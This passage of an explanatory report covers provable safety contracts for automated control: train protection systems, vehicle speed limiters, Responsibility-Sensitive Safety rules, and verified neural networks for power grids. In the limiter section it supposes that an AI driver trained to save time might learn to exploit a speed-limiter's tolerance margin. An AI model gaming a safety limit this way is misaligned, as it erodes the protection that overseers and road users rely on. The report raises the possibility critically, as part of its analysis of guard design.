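A misread speed limit is a different kind of error, because it jumps. If a car may mistake a 30 for a 50, a margin of 20 km/h would keep it legal, but it would then do 10 km/h whenever it read the 30 correctly. It would be better for the perception system to report a set $S$ of limits that might apply, and for the contract to require

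$$v \le \min S$$

If the camera can't tell whether a dirty sign shows 30 or 80, $S$ contains both and the car keeps to 30. In Brussels, the software would have had to keep 30 in the set until it had good evidence that the zone had ended. A larger set includes the legal limit more often, but it also makes the car drive needlessly slowly more often. Engineers can prove that the car never exceeds the lowest number in $S$, but they can only estimate from road tests how often the legal limit is at least that high.

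## What has happened where machines already enforce speed limits?

Trains have the longest record. On many railways a human drives, and a computer on board applies the brakes if the train is about to go too fast or too far. Europe's standard system is the European Train Control System (ETCS), and the American one is Positive Train Control (PTC), which a 2008 law made compulsory on the busiest lines. According to the Federal Railroad Administration's *Positive Train Control (PTC)*, PTC has operated on all 57,536 required route miles since December 2020.

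### How a train overrules its driver

The European Railway Agency's *Introduction to ETCS Braking Curves* (2020) explains the European calculation. Track equipment sends the train the speed limits and slopes ahead. For each place where the train must slow down or stop, the train's computer uses a braking condition like the one for a car nearing a slower zone. Several times a second, it calculates the last point at which it could trigger the emergency brake in time. The calculation allows for error in the measured speed and for the train's current acceleration, which may continue until the brakes take hold.

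In one of the Agency's examples, a train travelling at 300 km/h down a 1 percent slope has to stop. The display signals the driver to brake 7.5 km before the stopping point. If the train does not slow down, it is over the permitted speed nine seconds later. Four seconds after that, with about 6.4 km to go, the computer triggers emergency braking without the driver.

The distances are this long partly because the computer does not count on the brakes' normal performance:

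$$A_{\text{safe}} = A_{\text{normal}} \times K_{\text{dry}} \times K_{\text{wet}} + A_{\text{slope}}$$

In the example, $K_{\text{dry}}$ is about 0.8, low enough that only one emergency stop in a billion on dry rails would fall short of it. $K_{\text{wet}}$ is 0.893 and comes from field tests, because braking on wet rails is very hard to model. If the brakes normally deliver 1 m/s², the computer assumes about 0.71 m/s², and the downhill slope reduces that to about 0.62 m/s².

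The train operator supplies the brake data, while the track manager supplies the slopes and chooses the confidence level. This is an assume-guarantee contract in everyday use. The Agency warns against confusing the brakes' reliability with the computer's, which has a separate target of at most one failure to command braking in a billion hours.

Because a freight train's wagons change from trip to trip, somebody has to enter its braking power by hand, as a percentage, before departure. The computer converts this percentage into a braking curve, which is less exact than a curve based on stored data for the train. For the same three-coach train at 160 km/h, the total stopping distance is 2,464 meters with the percentage and 2,107 meters with stored data.

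### What proof has added

RATP, which runs the Paris metro, began by checking existing software. In the 1980s, the suburban line RER A was about to get computerized train protection with more than 60,000 lines of code. Engineers built a mathematical model of the code before it went into service in 1989. *25 years of Formal Methods at RATP* (Bonvoisin, 2017) reports that this exposed about 20 unsafe scenarios, which the engineers corrected.

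Engineers used the B method to develop all the safety-critical software, about 150,000 lines of code, for line 14 of the Paris metro, which opened without drivers in 1998. In this method, they start from a specification and prove each step that turns it into a program. This is the operator's own account, since Bonvoisin worked for RATP, but it includes the drawbacks. The method takes rare skills, and RATP found it less suitable for the equipment that sets routes, because the notation was too foreign to signalling engineers. RATP also uses a separate tool to check the configuration data against safety rules. Bonvoisin describes a complete proof of the whole system's safety as a goal, calling it "our Holy Grail".

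In *Verified Train Controllers for the Federal Railroad Administration Train Kinematics Model*, Kabra, Mitsch and Platzer used KeYmaera X, the theorem prover from the two-car highway proof, to prove that their controller never lets a freight train pass the point where its permission to travel ends. A freight train is harder to model than a car because its air brakes take hold gradually as the pressure change travels down the train. In one of the European Railway Agency's examples, the brakes of a 600-meter train take the equivalent of 12.8 seconds to build up. At 100 km/h, the train covers about 350 meters in that time.

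The slope also causes a circular problem. The controller has to calculate how steep the track could become within the next control cycle. That depends on how far the train could travel, which itself depends on the slope. Kabra and colleagues first assume the steepest slope on the railroad to get a crude upper limit on the speed, then use that limit to work out how much the slope could really change.

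They compared their controller with an existing PTC algorithm in simulation. A loaded train was travelling through a dip at 60 mph (97 km/h):

| Controller | Where the train stopped |
|---|---|
| Existing algorithm with its safety margin | 616 meters too early |
| Existing algorithm without the margin | 3 meters too late |
| Verified controller | 101 meters too early |

The performance goal is to stop no more than 305 meters early. The existing algorithm needs its margin because it calculates the motion in small steps, which introduces errors that are hard to predict. The verified controller can stop closer to the limit because its estimate of the stopping distance is provably never too short. The comparison doesn't show how often this matters, since the researchers picked the stopping point from the 19 out of 400 where the existing algorithm had underestimated the distance.

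The proof assumes that the locomotives can hold the train on the steepest slope. In a simulation that broke this assumption, a stationary train rolled past its limit before the air brakes had built up. The work has not gone beyond simulation. In *Designing a Verified Train Protection System*, Kabra (2023) wrote that she wanted to close the gaps between the research and what industry would find useful. Regulators already rely on models to some extent, though. *PTC Technical Bulletin PTC-14-03* (Lauby, 2020) allowed railroads to replace some field tests of braking with laboratory modelling if they had shown the model to be accurate.

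### Accidents prevented, and accidents out of reach

The NTSB, which investigates transport accidents in the United States, looked into 154 accidents between 1969 and 2019 that PTC would have prevented. Sumwalt (2018), then its chairman, told Congress that PTC would have prevented 22 of the accidents the agency had investigated since the 2008 law. Those 22 accidents killed 29 people and injured more than 500. These investigators' judgments about individual crashes are good evidence that PTC addresses a real cause of death, but they don't measure how far accidents have fallen since the railroads installed it.

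PTC can't prevent most deaths on US railroads. The Congressional Research Service's *Positive Train Control (PTC)* (2018) points out that the vast majority occur at level crossings or among people trespassing on the tracks. A train can obey every speed limit and still hit a car on a crossing. Sumwalt also objected that regulators had exempted some main-line tracks used by passenger trains. On the Cambrian Coast line, the equipment worked but had not received the speed limits.

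### Limiters in cars and buses

The devices used on roads are weaker. Most limit acceleration but can't brake, so a vehicle can still speed when going downhill or entering a slower zone.

London has fitted speed limiters to about half of its buses. In before-and-after comparisons on two routes, the share of time that buses spent speeding in 20 mph zones fell from 15 to 1 percent on one route and from 18 to 3 percent on the other. European researchers have also projected that limiters could greatly reduce deaths, such as by 21 percent in a Dutch study.

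The London and Dutch figures appear in a review by Yahoodik, Epstein and colleagues (2024), in *New York City Intelligent Speed Assistance Pilot Evaluation*, whose own study is better controlled. They compared 270 city vehicles and school buses that had limiters with 270 similar vehicles that did not, for 60 days before and after the devices came on. Most of the devices let the driver go up to 11 mph over the limit. The researchers counted only the time when a vehicle was going fast enough that the driver could plausibly have chosen to speed. This is the share of that time spent more than 11 mph over the limit:

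| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| With limiters | 3.17% | 1.14% |
| Without limiters | 3.13% | 3.43% |

The 64 percent reduction is convincing because the two groups started out almost equal and only one improved. However, the city did not assign the devices at random, and the vehicles in 110 of the 270 matched pairs differed in model year, model or the agency that used them. The study measured speeding, not crashes. Speeding did not change below the 11 mph threshold, where the device does nothing.

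New York's officials had earlier reported that vehicles in a 50-car pilot stayed within the device's parameters 99 percent of the time. Vehicles in the later study did so about 97 percent of the time without a limiter, so the pilot's figure suggests only a small improvement. Streetsblog NYC's *City Workers Drove Slower in Speed Governor Pilot* (2023) reported that drivers in the pilot could also press a button to switch the limiter off for 15 seconds, and did so hundreds of times in the first four months.

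The evaluation also covers 130 vehicles with a history of speeding. Their time above the threshold fell by 49 percent, but the test had no control group and covered only 30 days before and 30 days after. Some of these vehicles might have slowed down anyway, because the city picked them for their unusually high speeds.

The city chose a threshold of 11 mph over the limit because state law uses the same threshold for speed-camera tickets and because it wanted to make the devices easier for drivers to accept, according to Streetsblog NYC's *City's In-House Program Proves Speed Governors Work* (2026). It later lowered the setting to 10 mph. A fixed margin is proportionally largest on streets with low limits, where speeding does the most harm. Driving 11 mph over the limit exceeds a 50 mph limit by 22 percent but a 20 mph limit by 55 percent.

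In October 2026 the city announced that it would increase the number of vehicles with limiters from 1,000 to 3,000 by June 2029, out of a fleet of about 30,000. *Mamdani Administration To Add More Speed Control Devices Inside City-Owned Cars* (Kuntzman, 2026) describes the devices as preventing drivers from exceeding the speed limit, which leaves out the margin.

### Limiters as a penalty

Several US states now order speed limiters for drivers with a record of dangerous speeding. Virginia started first, and about 100 drivers there have received a limiter after a conviction for reckless driving, according to *States Are Forcing Speed-Limiter Devices on 'Super Speeders'* (Hurd, 2026). Some drivers report that the device misidentifies the road they are on. Tampering with it can lead to jail, and one driver has already got into trouble for doing so. Washington State, New Mexico, Georgia, Illinois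 and Maryland are setting up similar programs.

Under a state law passed in May 2026, New York City's program will apply to owners whose car gets 16 speed-camera tickets within 12 months. A city bill introduced in October would start the program on May 26, 2027, and fine owners $1,500 to $2,500 if they don't install the device and get another ticket (Sussman, 2026, *Super-Speeder Law Takes One Big Leap Forward*). None of these programs has yet produced a controlled comparison of crashes or speeding.

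### Trucks

Truck limiters are older and simpler. Many companies have long used devices that hold trucks to a single maximum speed, such as 65 mph, according to IIHS's *New report provides road map for fleets to roll out anti-speeding tech* (2026). These devices ignore the local limit, so a truck can still go 65 mph on a 25 mph street. The EU requires limiters set to at most 90 km/h on trucks over 3.5 tonnes. US regulators proposed a national requirement in 2016 but withdrew the proposal in 2025.

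Opponents of truck speed limiters worry that if trucks may do only 65 mph where cars do 75, the cars will keep catching up with them and somebody may fail to brake. Trucks with slightly different limiters also take a long time to pass each other. With a difference of 1 mph, gaining 80 meters takes about three minutes. But a truck has 25 percent less energy in a crash at 65 mph than at 75, and it needs less room to stop. Comparing the crash rates of companies with and without limiters doesn't settle the matter, because companies that choose limiters may also be more careful in other ways. *Intelligent speed assistance in fleet management* (Yahoodik, Epstein and colleagues, 2026) drew on the experience of 13 fleets with limiters that follow the local limit and found that speeding generally fell, but it has the same problem.

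### What carries over to an AI driver

Railways show that a fairly simple computer can overrule a driver without any model of how the driver makes decisions. Paris line 14 comes closest to the AI case, because software drives the trains. Bonvoisin's diagram of the system labels the limit of the train's permitted movement as safety-critical, but not the stopping target for the driving software. A provable contract separates the enforcing device from the AI controller in the same way, although line 14's driving software is conventional and does not learn.

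But a train is easier to control than a car. It moves along a single line, and signals keep other trains off the track ahead. One organization supplies the data on slopes and speed limits for the whole route. A car has none of these advantages, and nobody tests its brakes and tires before each trip.

The road devices offer less of a model, because nearly all of them include a way around the limit:

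| Device | Limit it enforces | What the driver can do |
|---|---|---|
| New York City fleet | Usually the posted limit plus 10 or 11 mph | Switch it off for 15 seconds |
| Virginia | The posted limit | Go 5 mph over for 30 seconds, twice each time the car is started |
| New York repeat speeders (planned) | The posted limit | Use an override button whose details are undecided |
| Fixed truck limiter | One maximum for all roads | Nothing |

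An AI driver wouldn't need a margin to make it accept the device. But the overrides also exist for merging into faster traffic, which a driverless car has to do too, so somebody would have to decide whether the AI may use them.

New York's 64 percent doesn't carry over to AI drivers because it depends on how often the city's employees used to speed. The remaining 1.14 percent is more informative. Some of it comes from hills and zone boundaries, where a device without brakes would also fail to keep an AI under the limit. Drivers may also adapt to the device. The vehicles with a history of speeding spent slightly more time between 1 and 11 mph over the limit once they had limiters, and an AI trained to save time might learn to use that margin too.

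## Can a contract guarantee that a car causes no crash?

A car that never exceeds the speed limit can still run into the car in front, pull out into someone's path or hit a pedestrian. The best-known formal rule against causing crashes is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), of the driver-assistance company Mobileye, set it out in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*.

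A car with others on every side cannot stop one of them from swerving into it, and the only way to avoid such situations is to stay parked. Instead of trying to rule out all crashes, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) formalizes five common-sense rules: don't hit anyone from behind, don't cut in recklessly, don't insist on your right of way, be careful where your view is limited, and avoid any crash that you can avoid without causing another.

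### The safe following distance

The first rule requires a gap that lets the rear car stop even if the front car suddenly brakes hard. In slightly simplified notation, the smallest safe gap is

$$d_{\min} = \Big[\, v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}} \,\Big]_+$$

Here $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars. The rear car needs a response time $\rho$ before it brakes, and may still be accelerating at up to $a$ during that time. The first two terms give the distance it covers while responding. It then brakes at $b_{\min}$ or harder, and the third term is its braking distance from the speed it has reached. The last term is the front car's stopping distance if it brakes at $b_{\max}$, the hardest braking the rear car has to expect. The plus sign means that a negative result counts as zero.

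Suppose, for illustration, that both cars are travelling at the same speed, the response time is 0.5 seconds, $a$ is 2 m/s² and $b_{\min}$ is 4 m/s².

| Hardest braking expected of the front car | Safe gap at 50 km/h | Safe gap at 100 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 18.8 m | 53.4 m |
| 8 m/s² | 22.8 m | 69.4 m |
| 10 m/s² | 25.3 m | 79.1 m |
| Stops dead | 34.9 m | 117.7 m |

In the last row, the car treats everything ahead of it as a stationary wall, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject because traffic could not flow normally. But it is dangerous to expect too little braking from the car in front. If the rear car allows for braking at 8 m/s² and the front car brakes at 10 m/s², the rear car may hit it at about 16 km/h in the 50 km/h case. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted regulators to choose these values, because they determine what drivers may expect of each other. The values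 could differ for robotic cars, which respond faster, and for wet or icy roads.

### What is proved

When the gap falls below $d_{\min}$, the rear car must make a "proper response". It may accelerate at no more than $a$ during the response time, and must then brake at $b_{\min}$ or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. A stationary car that is too close must not set off.

The proof starts from the fact that two cars can't collide while the gap between them is safe. At the moment the gap stops being safe, it is still just long enough for the proper response to prevent a collision. The response ends with a safe gap or a stationary car, and the same argument applies the next time the gap becomes unsafe. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formalized this part of RSS in KeYmaera X, the theorem prover used in the two-car highway proof, and proved that no collision occurs.

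RSS also defines a safe sideways distance. Two cars are in danger only if they are too close both lengthwise and sideways, and the response depends on which distance became unsafe last. A car that drifts toward its neighbor has to stop drifting, and a car that catches up with another has to brake. At junctions, the response also depends on who has priority. A car can work out its response to each neighbor separately and then follow the strictest, because the rules never conflict. To avoid conflicts, the basic rules don't require a car to speed up when another approaches fast from behind, since it might have to brake for the car in front at the same moment.

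The full theorem is that no collisions can occur if all road users follow the rules. It assumes that they correctly perceive whatever is in view and that their brakes deliver at least $b_{\min}$.

The guarantee is much weaker for a single RSS car among ordinary drivers. The car will not hit a car in front that brakes no harder than $b_{\max}$ and doesn't reverse. In other situations, RSS guarantees only that the car won't be to blame for a crash. RSS holds road users responsible for a crash if they did not make the proper response beforehand, so a car that always responds properly is never responsible, by definition. A more substantial result is that whenever two road users who can see each other collide, at least one of them broke the rules.

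Two vehicles can crash even though neither broke the rules. Suppose a car follows another at a safe distance, and the leading car swerves at the last moment to avoid a stationary vehicle. If the following car has no room to swerve, it may hit the stationary vehicle. It is not responsible, because it was allowed to assume that the leader would brake in time for anything ahead. The leader broke the rules but was not in the crash.

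The fifth rule can also conflict with an absolute speed limit, as in the earlier example of the truck approaching from behind. Mobileye's *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* ranks avoiding a crash above rules about lane lines and road shoulders.

### Pedestrians and blocked views

RSS applies the same rules to pedestrians as to vehicles, but with different parameter values. A person standing in a residential street might walk off in any direction. With a response time of half a second and acceleration and braking of 2 m/s², they would cover 50 cm before stopping, so a car must be able to stop outside a circle of that radius. For a pedestrian running at 10 km/h, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give a stopping distance of about 15 meters, but the same assumptions give only about 5. Under RSS, if the car enters the runner's path from farther away than the runner's stopping distance and the runner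 doesn't stop, the runner is responsible.

Responsibility also depends on who has priority. If a pedestrian is waiting at a red light, an approaching car may keep its normal speed. It must brake if the pedestrian steps out while there is still room to stop, but it is not responsible for hitting them if there isn't enough room.

A contract needs further assumptions when the car's view is blocked. A car that had to allow for traffic coming from behind a building at any speed could never pull out. RSS therefore sets a maximum speed for hidden vehicles, and the car has to approach slowly enough to cope with a vehicle travelling at up to that speed. The paper allows the car to assume that a child hidden behind a parked car will not run into its path, although a careful human driver on a street full of parked cars would assume that a child might.

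A regulator could require the more cautious assumption, which would amount to a lower speed limit. A car with the response time and braking from the table could travel at no more than about 26 km/h if it had to stop for a child who appears 10 meters ahead. The guard by Patiño Idarraga and colleagues similarly converts the distance to a hazard into a maximum speed for several of its rules. A speed limiter could enforce this maximum, but it would need a reliable value for the distance.

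### The argument over "provably safe"

David Manheim's 2024 post *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars* proposed a provably safe car based on RSS, as a concrete answer to critics who consider proofs useless for machines in the physical world. The design has three layers. The first is a microkernel, a very small operating-system core, proven free of certain software errors. The second is a provably correct gate that makes the driving AI obey the RSS rules, though it may leave the AI too little freedom to drive well, as discussed earlier. The third is a conventional engineering estimate of how often the sensors fail. Manheim argued that together these layers would give the car a provable limit on its risk.

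He originally wrote that if everyone follows the rules, these cars will only "have" accidents if their sensors are wrong. A commenter called this plainly false, because the road might be slippery or the software might misread its layout. The commenter thought the RSS proof applied to a toy world that doesn't even include pedestrians. Manheim pointed out that the paper does cover pedestrians, and the commenter replied that it does so briefly and assumes they follow the rules too.

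The commenter was wrong that the model leaves out pedestrians, but right about how it treats them and about Manheim's sentence. Manheim changed "have" to "cause" and added exceptions, such as pedestrians who jump out in front of the car. The corrected sentence is better but still too strong, because a car with perfect sensors can cause a crash if it overestimates its grip on ice. Manheim answered that ordinary engineering analysis deals with brakes and slippery roads. That is reasonable, but the guarantee must then list grip among its assumptions.

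Tom Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher, argued that safety in an open world cannot be proved. Safety engineers traditionally work with known failure rates for parts such as brakes. But a perception system also has to recognize when it is seeing something unlike its training data, so that the car can be cautious, and Dietterich believes nobody can guarantee this. Predicting movement is just as open-ended, since roads also have toddlers, deer, kangaroos and new kinds of scooter. He added that keeping a design safe requires people to keep investigating near misses, and budget cuts or staff turnover can stop that work.

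Manheim agreed with the general claim but said it did not affect his narrower one, that the car would not *cause* crashes. He is right that nobody can guarantee more than that for a car in traffic. But Dietterich's objection also applies to the narrower claim, because the third layer needs a failure rate for perception. Engineers can measure how often a camera breaks, but not how often a neural network will miss things nobody has thought to test.

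Dietterich suggested calling the field "provable safety modulo assumptions", meaning safety proved under a stated list of assumptions. He also suggested measuring progress by how far researchers can shrink that list. Manheim liked this and retitled his post to match. The phrase fits RSS well because most of the remaining disagreement is about whether the assumptions are acceptable.

### Who chooses the assumptions?

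In 2022 the engineering association IEEE published IEEE 2846, a standard on what an automated car has to assume about other road users. An overview by IEEE (2022) defines behavior as "reasonably foreseeable" if it is technically possible and occurs at a credible or measurable rate. The standard lists the quantities that need a limit in each of several scenarios. For example, a car following another must assume some maximum braking for the one ahead, but the standard doesn't give the number. The overview cites a German regulation that lets automated cars assume the car ahead will brake at no more than 10 m/s².

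The choice of limits can make a big difference. Studies cited in the overview put pedestrians' top speed anywhere from 1.8 m/s, for walking in a laboratory, to 12.4 m/s, close to that of the fastest sprinters. *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data* (2023) derived limits for four scenarios from recorded traffic. This bases the limits on evidence, but somebody still has to decide how rare a behavior must be before a car may ignore it.

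IEEE's working group states that the standard does not cover errors in perception and prediction or guarantee the safety of the whole system. An amendment in May 2026 added scenarios and types of road users, according to a status report by IEEE (2026). The group's eight voting members are all companies, including Waymo, Zoox, Nvidia and Uber, while regulators occasionally attend as observers. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had wanted regulators to set the values.

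### Too cautious, or not cautious enough

*Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) applied the RSS distance to drone recordings of German motorways. The researchers chose the rear car's braking so that the distance roughly matched a German rule of thumb, half the speedometer reading in meters (50 meters at 100 km/h). In the table's example with 8 m/s² for the front car, this means raising $b_{\min}$ from 4 to about 4.9 m/s². The higher value is convenient for picking out risky moments in recordings, but a car on the road would need brakes that deliver it.

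Researchers also use RSS to evaluate simulated drives. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) uses it to find crashes that the automated car was responsible for. *ScenePilot* (2026) looks for situations that are difficult but physically solvable, and replaces the RSS distances with shorter ones because the originals are deliberately conservative.

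A car can easily avoid rear-end crashes by staying far behind the vehicle ahead. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026), the open-source driving software Autoware followed another vehicle in 120 runs without a collision, even when that vehicle braked to a stop. But its shortest time gap while cruising was between 5.5 and 9.4 seconds, compared with 1.4 to 2.8 seconds for the first three rows of the table.

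Some newer versions of RSS adapt their parameters to the situation. *SafeCast* (2025) predicts how other vehicles will move, using braking and acceleration limits inferred from their recorded movements to avoid excessive caution. This should improve predictions, but it is a risky basis for a guarantee, because a driver who has braked gently so far can still brake hard. *VLM-CASE* (2026) bases the car's assumed braking on the reported condition of the road surface and adds distance when visibility is poor. This information comes from a vision-language model, an AI that interprets images, so the safe distance depends on an AI's judgment.

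### Cars from different manufacturers

Two cars that pass the same test may still be unsafe together. Li, Fiaschi and colleagues (2026), in *Compatibility and future-proof testing for multi-agent systems*, show this for a line of cars in a single lane. They also point out that the IEEE 2846 standard doesn't specify a test or how the automated car itself should behave.

Two cars can each pass a safety test with a reference car and still crash into each other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a regulator tests each new model with a reference car that brakes at 6 m/s². All cars travel at 72 km/h, 20 meters apart, and start braking half a second after the car ahead does. Car A brakes at 5 m/s² and needs 50 meters to stop. It has 53 meters behind the reference car, so it passes. Car B brakes at 8 m/s². The reference car needs 43 meters to stop and has 45 meters behind car B, so car B also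 passes. But car A, which needs 50 meters, would have only 45 behind car B and would hit it at about 25 km/h.

Li and colleagues work out a test that prevents this. A new car must brake no harder than the reference car and stop within the same distance, unless it can stop quickly enough to safely follow even the hardest-braking car possible. Car B would therefore fail because its brakes are too strong, unless its manufacturer limited its braking to 6 m/s².

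RSS limits braking for the same reason. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) objects that a driver can be blamed under RSS for breaking the rules even when doing so helps someone else. For example, if a car brakes harder than $b_{\max}$ to save a child and is hit by a car behind that kept its distance, the first car is responsible under RSS.

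## What can be guaranteed about an AI that helps run a power grid?

A power grid's wires store almost no energy, so at every moment power stations have to produce as much electricity as customers use. If they produce too little, the missing energy comes out of the spinning generators, which slow down. The frequency of the alternating current then falls below its normal value of 50 hertz in Europe or 60 in North America. If they produce too much, the frequency rises. The voltage also has to stay within a set range at every point of the network, and no line may carry so much current that it overheats.

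An AI could help by deciding how much each power station produces, or when a household battery charges. Whatever it decides, other equipment already enforces some of the limits:

| Limit | What goes wrong outside it | What acts automatically |
|---|---|---|
| Supply equals demand, so the frequency stays normal | Generators slow down or speed up until they disconnect | Load shedding, which cuts off some customers when the frequency falls too low |
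| Voltage stays in its band | Equipment fails or suffers damage | Relays that disconnect the equipment |
| Line current stays below its maximum | The line overheats and sags | Relays that open the line's circuit breakers |

A protective relay measures current or voltage and opens a breaker within a fraction of a second when the reading is out of bounds. It resembles the device that enforces a provable contract because it works the same way whether a storm, a person or an AI caused the problem. But its fallback, disconnecting the equipment it protects, can strain the rest of the grid, whereas a car's fallback, braking, does not make other cars go faster. When a relay disconnects a line, the power shifts to other lines, and when it disconnects a power station, the remaining stations have to make up the difference.

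### A battery on a local line

Suppose an AI controls a battery at the end of a local line. When the battery feeds power into the line, the voltage at its end rises by approximately

$$\Delta V \approx \frac{RP + XQ}{V}$$

$P$ is the power the battery supplies, and $V$ is the line's nominal voltage. $R$ is the line's resistance, and $X$ is its reactance, the added opposition to alternating current from magnetic fields. $Q$ is reactive power, which flows back and forth between the battery and the grid each cycle without doing work. A device that absorbs reactive power has a negative $Q$ and lowers the voltage.

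The numbers in this example are invented. The line has a nominal voltage of 400 V, an $R$ of 0.2 ohms and an $X$ of 0.08 ohms. The voltage may vary by 5 percent, so the maximum is 420 V. Before the battery does anything, the voltage is 408 V. Electricity prices are high, so the AI tries to sell 30 kW. That would raise the voltage by 0.2 × 30,000 / 400 = 15 V, to 423 V, which is 3 V above the maximum.

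A filter between the AI and the battery can prevent this by enforcing

$$RP + XQ \le V\,(V_{\max} - V_0)$$

where $V_0$ is the voltage without the battery. With no reactive power, the filter trims the command to 24 kW. Alternatively, it could let the battery supply the full 30 kW while absorbing 15 kilovars of reactive power (the unit is the reactive counterpart of the kilowatt), which lowers the voltage by 3 V. A similar inequality limits charging, which can pull the voltage too low.

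This calculation is as simple as the speed limiter's, and the fallback is simpler because a battery can stop. The weak point is $V_0$, which depends on everyone else on the line. Suppose a neighbor has an identical battery and filter at the same spot. Both filters start from 408 V and allow 24 kW. Together, the batteries raise the voltage by 24 V, to 432 V, even though each filter's calculation is correct.

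The grid company could give each battery half of the room, or 12 kW. The voltage would then stay within the limit whatever either AI does, as long as nothing else on the line changes. Bozga and Sifakis keep vehicles apart in the same way, by giving each one its own stretch of road. But when one battery is idle, the other still can't use more than its half.

### Neural networks that set the power stations

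On a larger scale, operators have to find the cheapest combination of power station outputs that meets demand and respects the limits of the generators and lines, a problem engineers call optimal power flow. Solving it exactly takes a lot of computation, and operators need new solutions more often because of wind and solar power. A neural network trained on thousands of solved examples can estimate the answer far faster, but following its estimate may overload a line.

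Venzke, Qu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Optimal Power Flow*, were the first to calculate how bad such an estimate could get. Their networks had three layers of 50 neurons, and each neuron either passes its input on or outputs zero. They used a variable that is 0 or 1 to represent which of the two each neuron does, so they could write the whole network as a set of linear equations and inequalities. An optimization program could then search for the pattern of demand that makes the network break a limit by the most. Because the program solves the problem exactly, no pattern in the permitted range can cause a larger violation.

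They applied this to seven model grids with between 9 and 300 buses, the points where lines, generators and customers connect. Each customer's demand could vary between 60 and 100 percent of its maximum. The table compares the worst violations among 100,000 sampled cases with the guaranteed worst case for four of the grids, averaged over five networks each:

| Buses | Generator limits: worst sample | Generator limits: guaranteed worst | Line limits: worst sample | Line limits: guaranteed worst |
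|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 2.5 MW | 2.8 MW | 1.8 MW | 1.9 MW |
| 57 | 4.2 MW | 23.7 MW | 0 | 0 |
| 118 | 149 MW | 998 MW | 16 MW | 511 MW |
| 300 | 475 MW | 3,659 MW | 693 MW | 3,449 MW |

The zero for the 57-bus grid is a guarantee that no demand in the range can make the network overload a line. The other figures are only upper limits on the size of a violation, and some are very large. For the 118-bus grid, 998 MW is nearly a quarter of the maximum demand. A line overload on the same grid could be about 33 times as large as the worst found in the samples, so testing alone would have greatly understated the possible overload.

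The worst cases occurred at the edges of the permitted range of demand, which suggests training the network on a wider range than it will meet in use. In three of the grids, cutting 8 percentage points off each end of the permitted range reduced every worst case to less than a fifth of its original size.

These results use a simplification called DC power flow, which treats the voltage as constant everywhere and ignores reactive power, so proofs based on it don't cover voltage. *Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Minimising Worst-Case Violations in DC Optimal Power Flow* (Nellikkath and Chatzivasileiadis, 2021) reduced the worst-case violations by building the physics into the training, but it used the same simplification.

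Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, dropped the simplification and went up to 793 buses. They also changed the training. A fast verification method calculated an upper bound on the worst violation, and the training penalized the network for that bound as well as for its errors on examples. Afterwards, they used α,β-CROWN, the winner of the verification competition described earlier, to bound the violations of the finished networks. These are the results for voltage, as a fraction of the nominal voltage:

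| Buses | Bound after ordinary training | Bound after the new training | Worst in 5,000 test cases after the new training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57 | 3.44 | 0.13 | 0.00 |
| 118 | 1.32 | 0.38 | 0.02 |
| 300 | 2.73 | 0.37 | 0.08 |
| 793 | 53.0 | 0.35 | 0.05 |

The improvement is large, but a guarantee that the voltage will be at most 35 percent outside its allowed band is too loose to be useful on a grid where that band is 5 percent either way. The real worst case may be much better than the bound, because the verifier ran for only a few minutes per limit and returned the bound it had reached by then. For line currents, the new training lowered the bound to zero on the 57-bus grid but not on the larger ones. Giraud and colleagues describe all the operating limits as verified, meaning that they could put a bound on every violation, even where that bound is above zero.

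These networks predict the voltage at every bus, which makes the other quantities easy to calculate and therefore to verify, but the predicted voltages don't quite correspond to the actual demand. On the 793-bus grid, the total demand implied by the voltages was within about 1 percent of the actual total, while the average match for an individual customer's bus was only 85 percent. Giraud and colleagues also tested networks that predict only the generators' settings and leave the rest to a conventional power-flow program. These match demand exactly, but the verifier can't analyze that program, so it can't bound the line currents.

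The second design may still be more useful to a grid operator. The conventional program works out the voltages and currents that would result from the network's proposal, so a gate could reject any proposal that breaks a limit and fall back on the slow exact method. Even with this calculation included, the networks were 40 to 140 times faster than solving the full problem. Here again, checking a solution takes less computation than finding one, and nobody has to prove anything about the network. The check is only as good as its model, which describes a grid in a steady state. Giraud and colleagues leave for future work the limits on how fast generators can change their output.

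### SAGEflex: a thousand small devices

Household batteries, heat pumps and electric cars could together replace several large power stations when the grid needs flexibility, but there are too many of them for a control center to instruct one by one. Each device could instead have its own small AI, trained together with the others but acting alone. University of Oxford's *SAGEflex project to address lack of rigorous AI safeguarding* explains that grid operators have not adopted this method because it lacks safety guarantees. SAGEflex, which ran from February 2025 to May 2026 with funding from a British research programme on guaranteed-safe AI, aimed to provide those guarantees. According to PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex*, the project's aims included test problems, a software platform and support for a "gatekeeper" that checks an AI's decisions.

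*GradMAP* (Zhou, Zeng and Morstyn, 2026) has a training method as its main technical result. The study simulated 334 batteries, 333 heat pumps and 333 small generators on a standard model grid with 123 buses. Each device has a neural network with a single layer of 16 neurons. The network receives eight local inputs, such as the time, the price of electricity and the voltage at the device's own connection. The devices do not communicate. During training, a model of the grid calculates how each device's action affects the voltages, and the networks are penalised when a voltage leaves its permitted band of plus or minus 5 percent. The penalty grows for as long as violations continue.

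On one test day, devices trained on prices alone raised the voltage as high as 1.086 times its nominal value, because too many of them sold power in the expensive afternoon hours. With the penalty, the maximum was just under 1.060, so the largest violation fell from 0.036 to just under 0.010, but the day's operating cost rose by about 6 percent. Over a month of test days, the devices cost about 12 percent less to run than under a simple fixed routine. Training took 15 minutes on one workstation.

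The method treats the various limits very differently:

| Limit | How the method handles it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The device's maximum power | The software cuts off any command above it | Holds whatever the neural network does |
| Battery never overfull or below empty, room never too hot or cold | The model assumes that the device stops by itself | Holds if the real device does |
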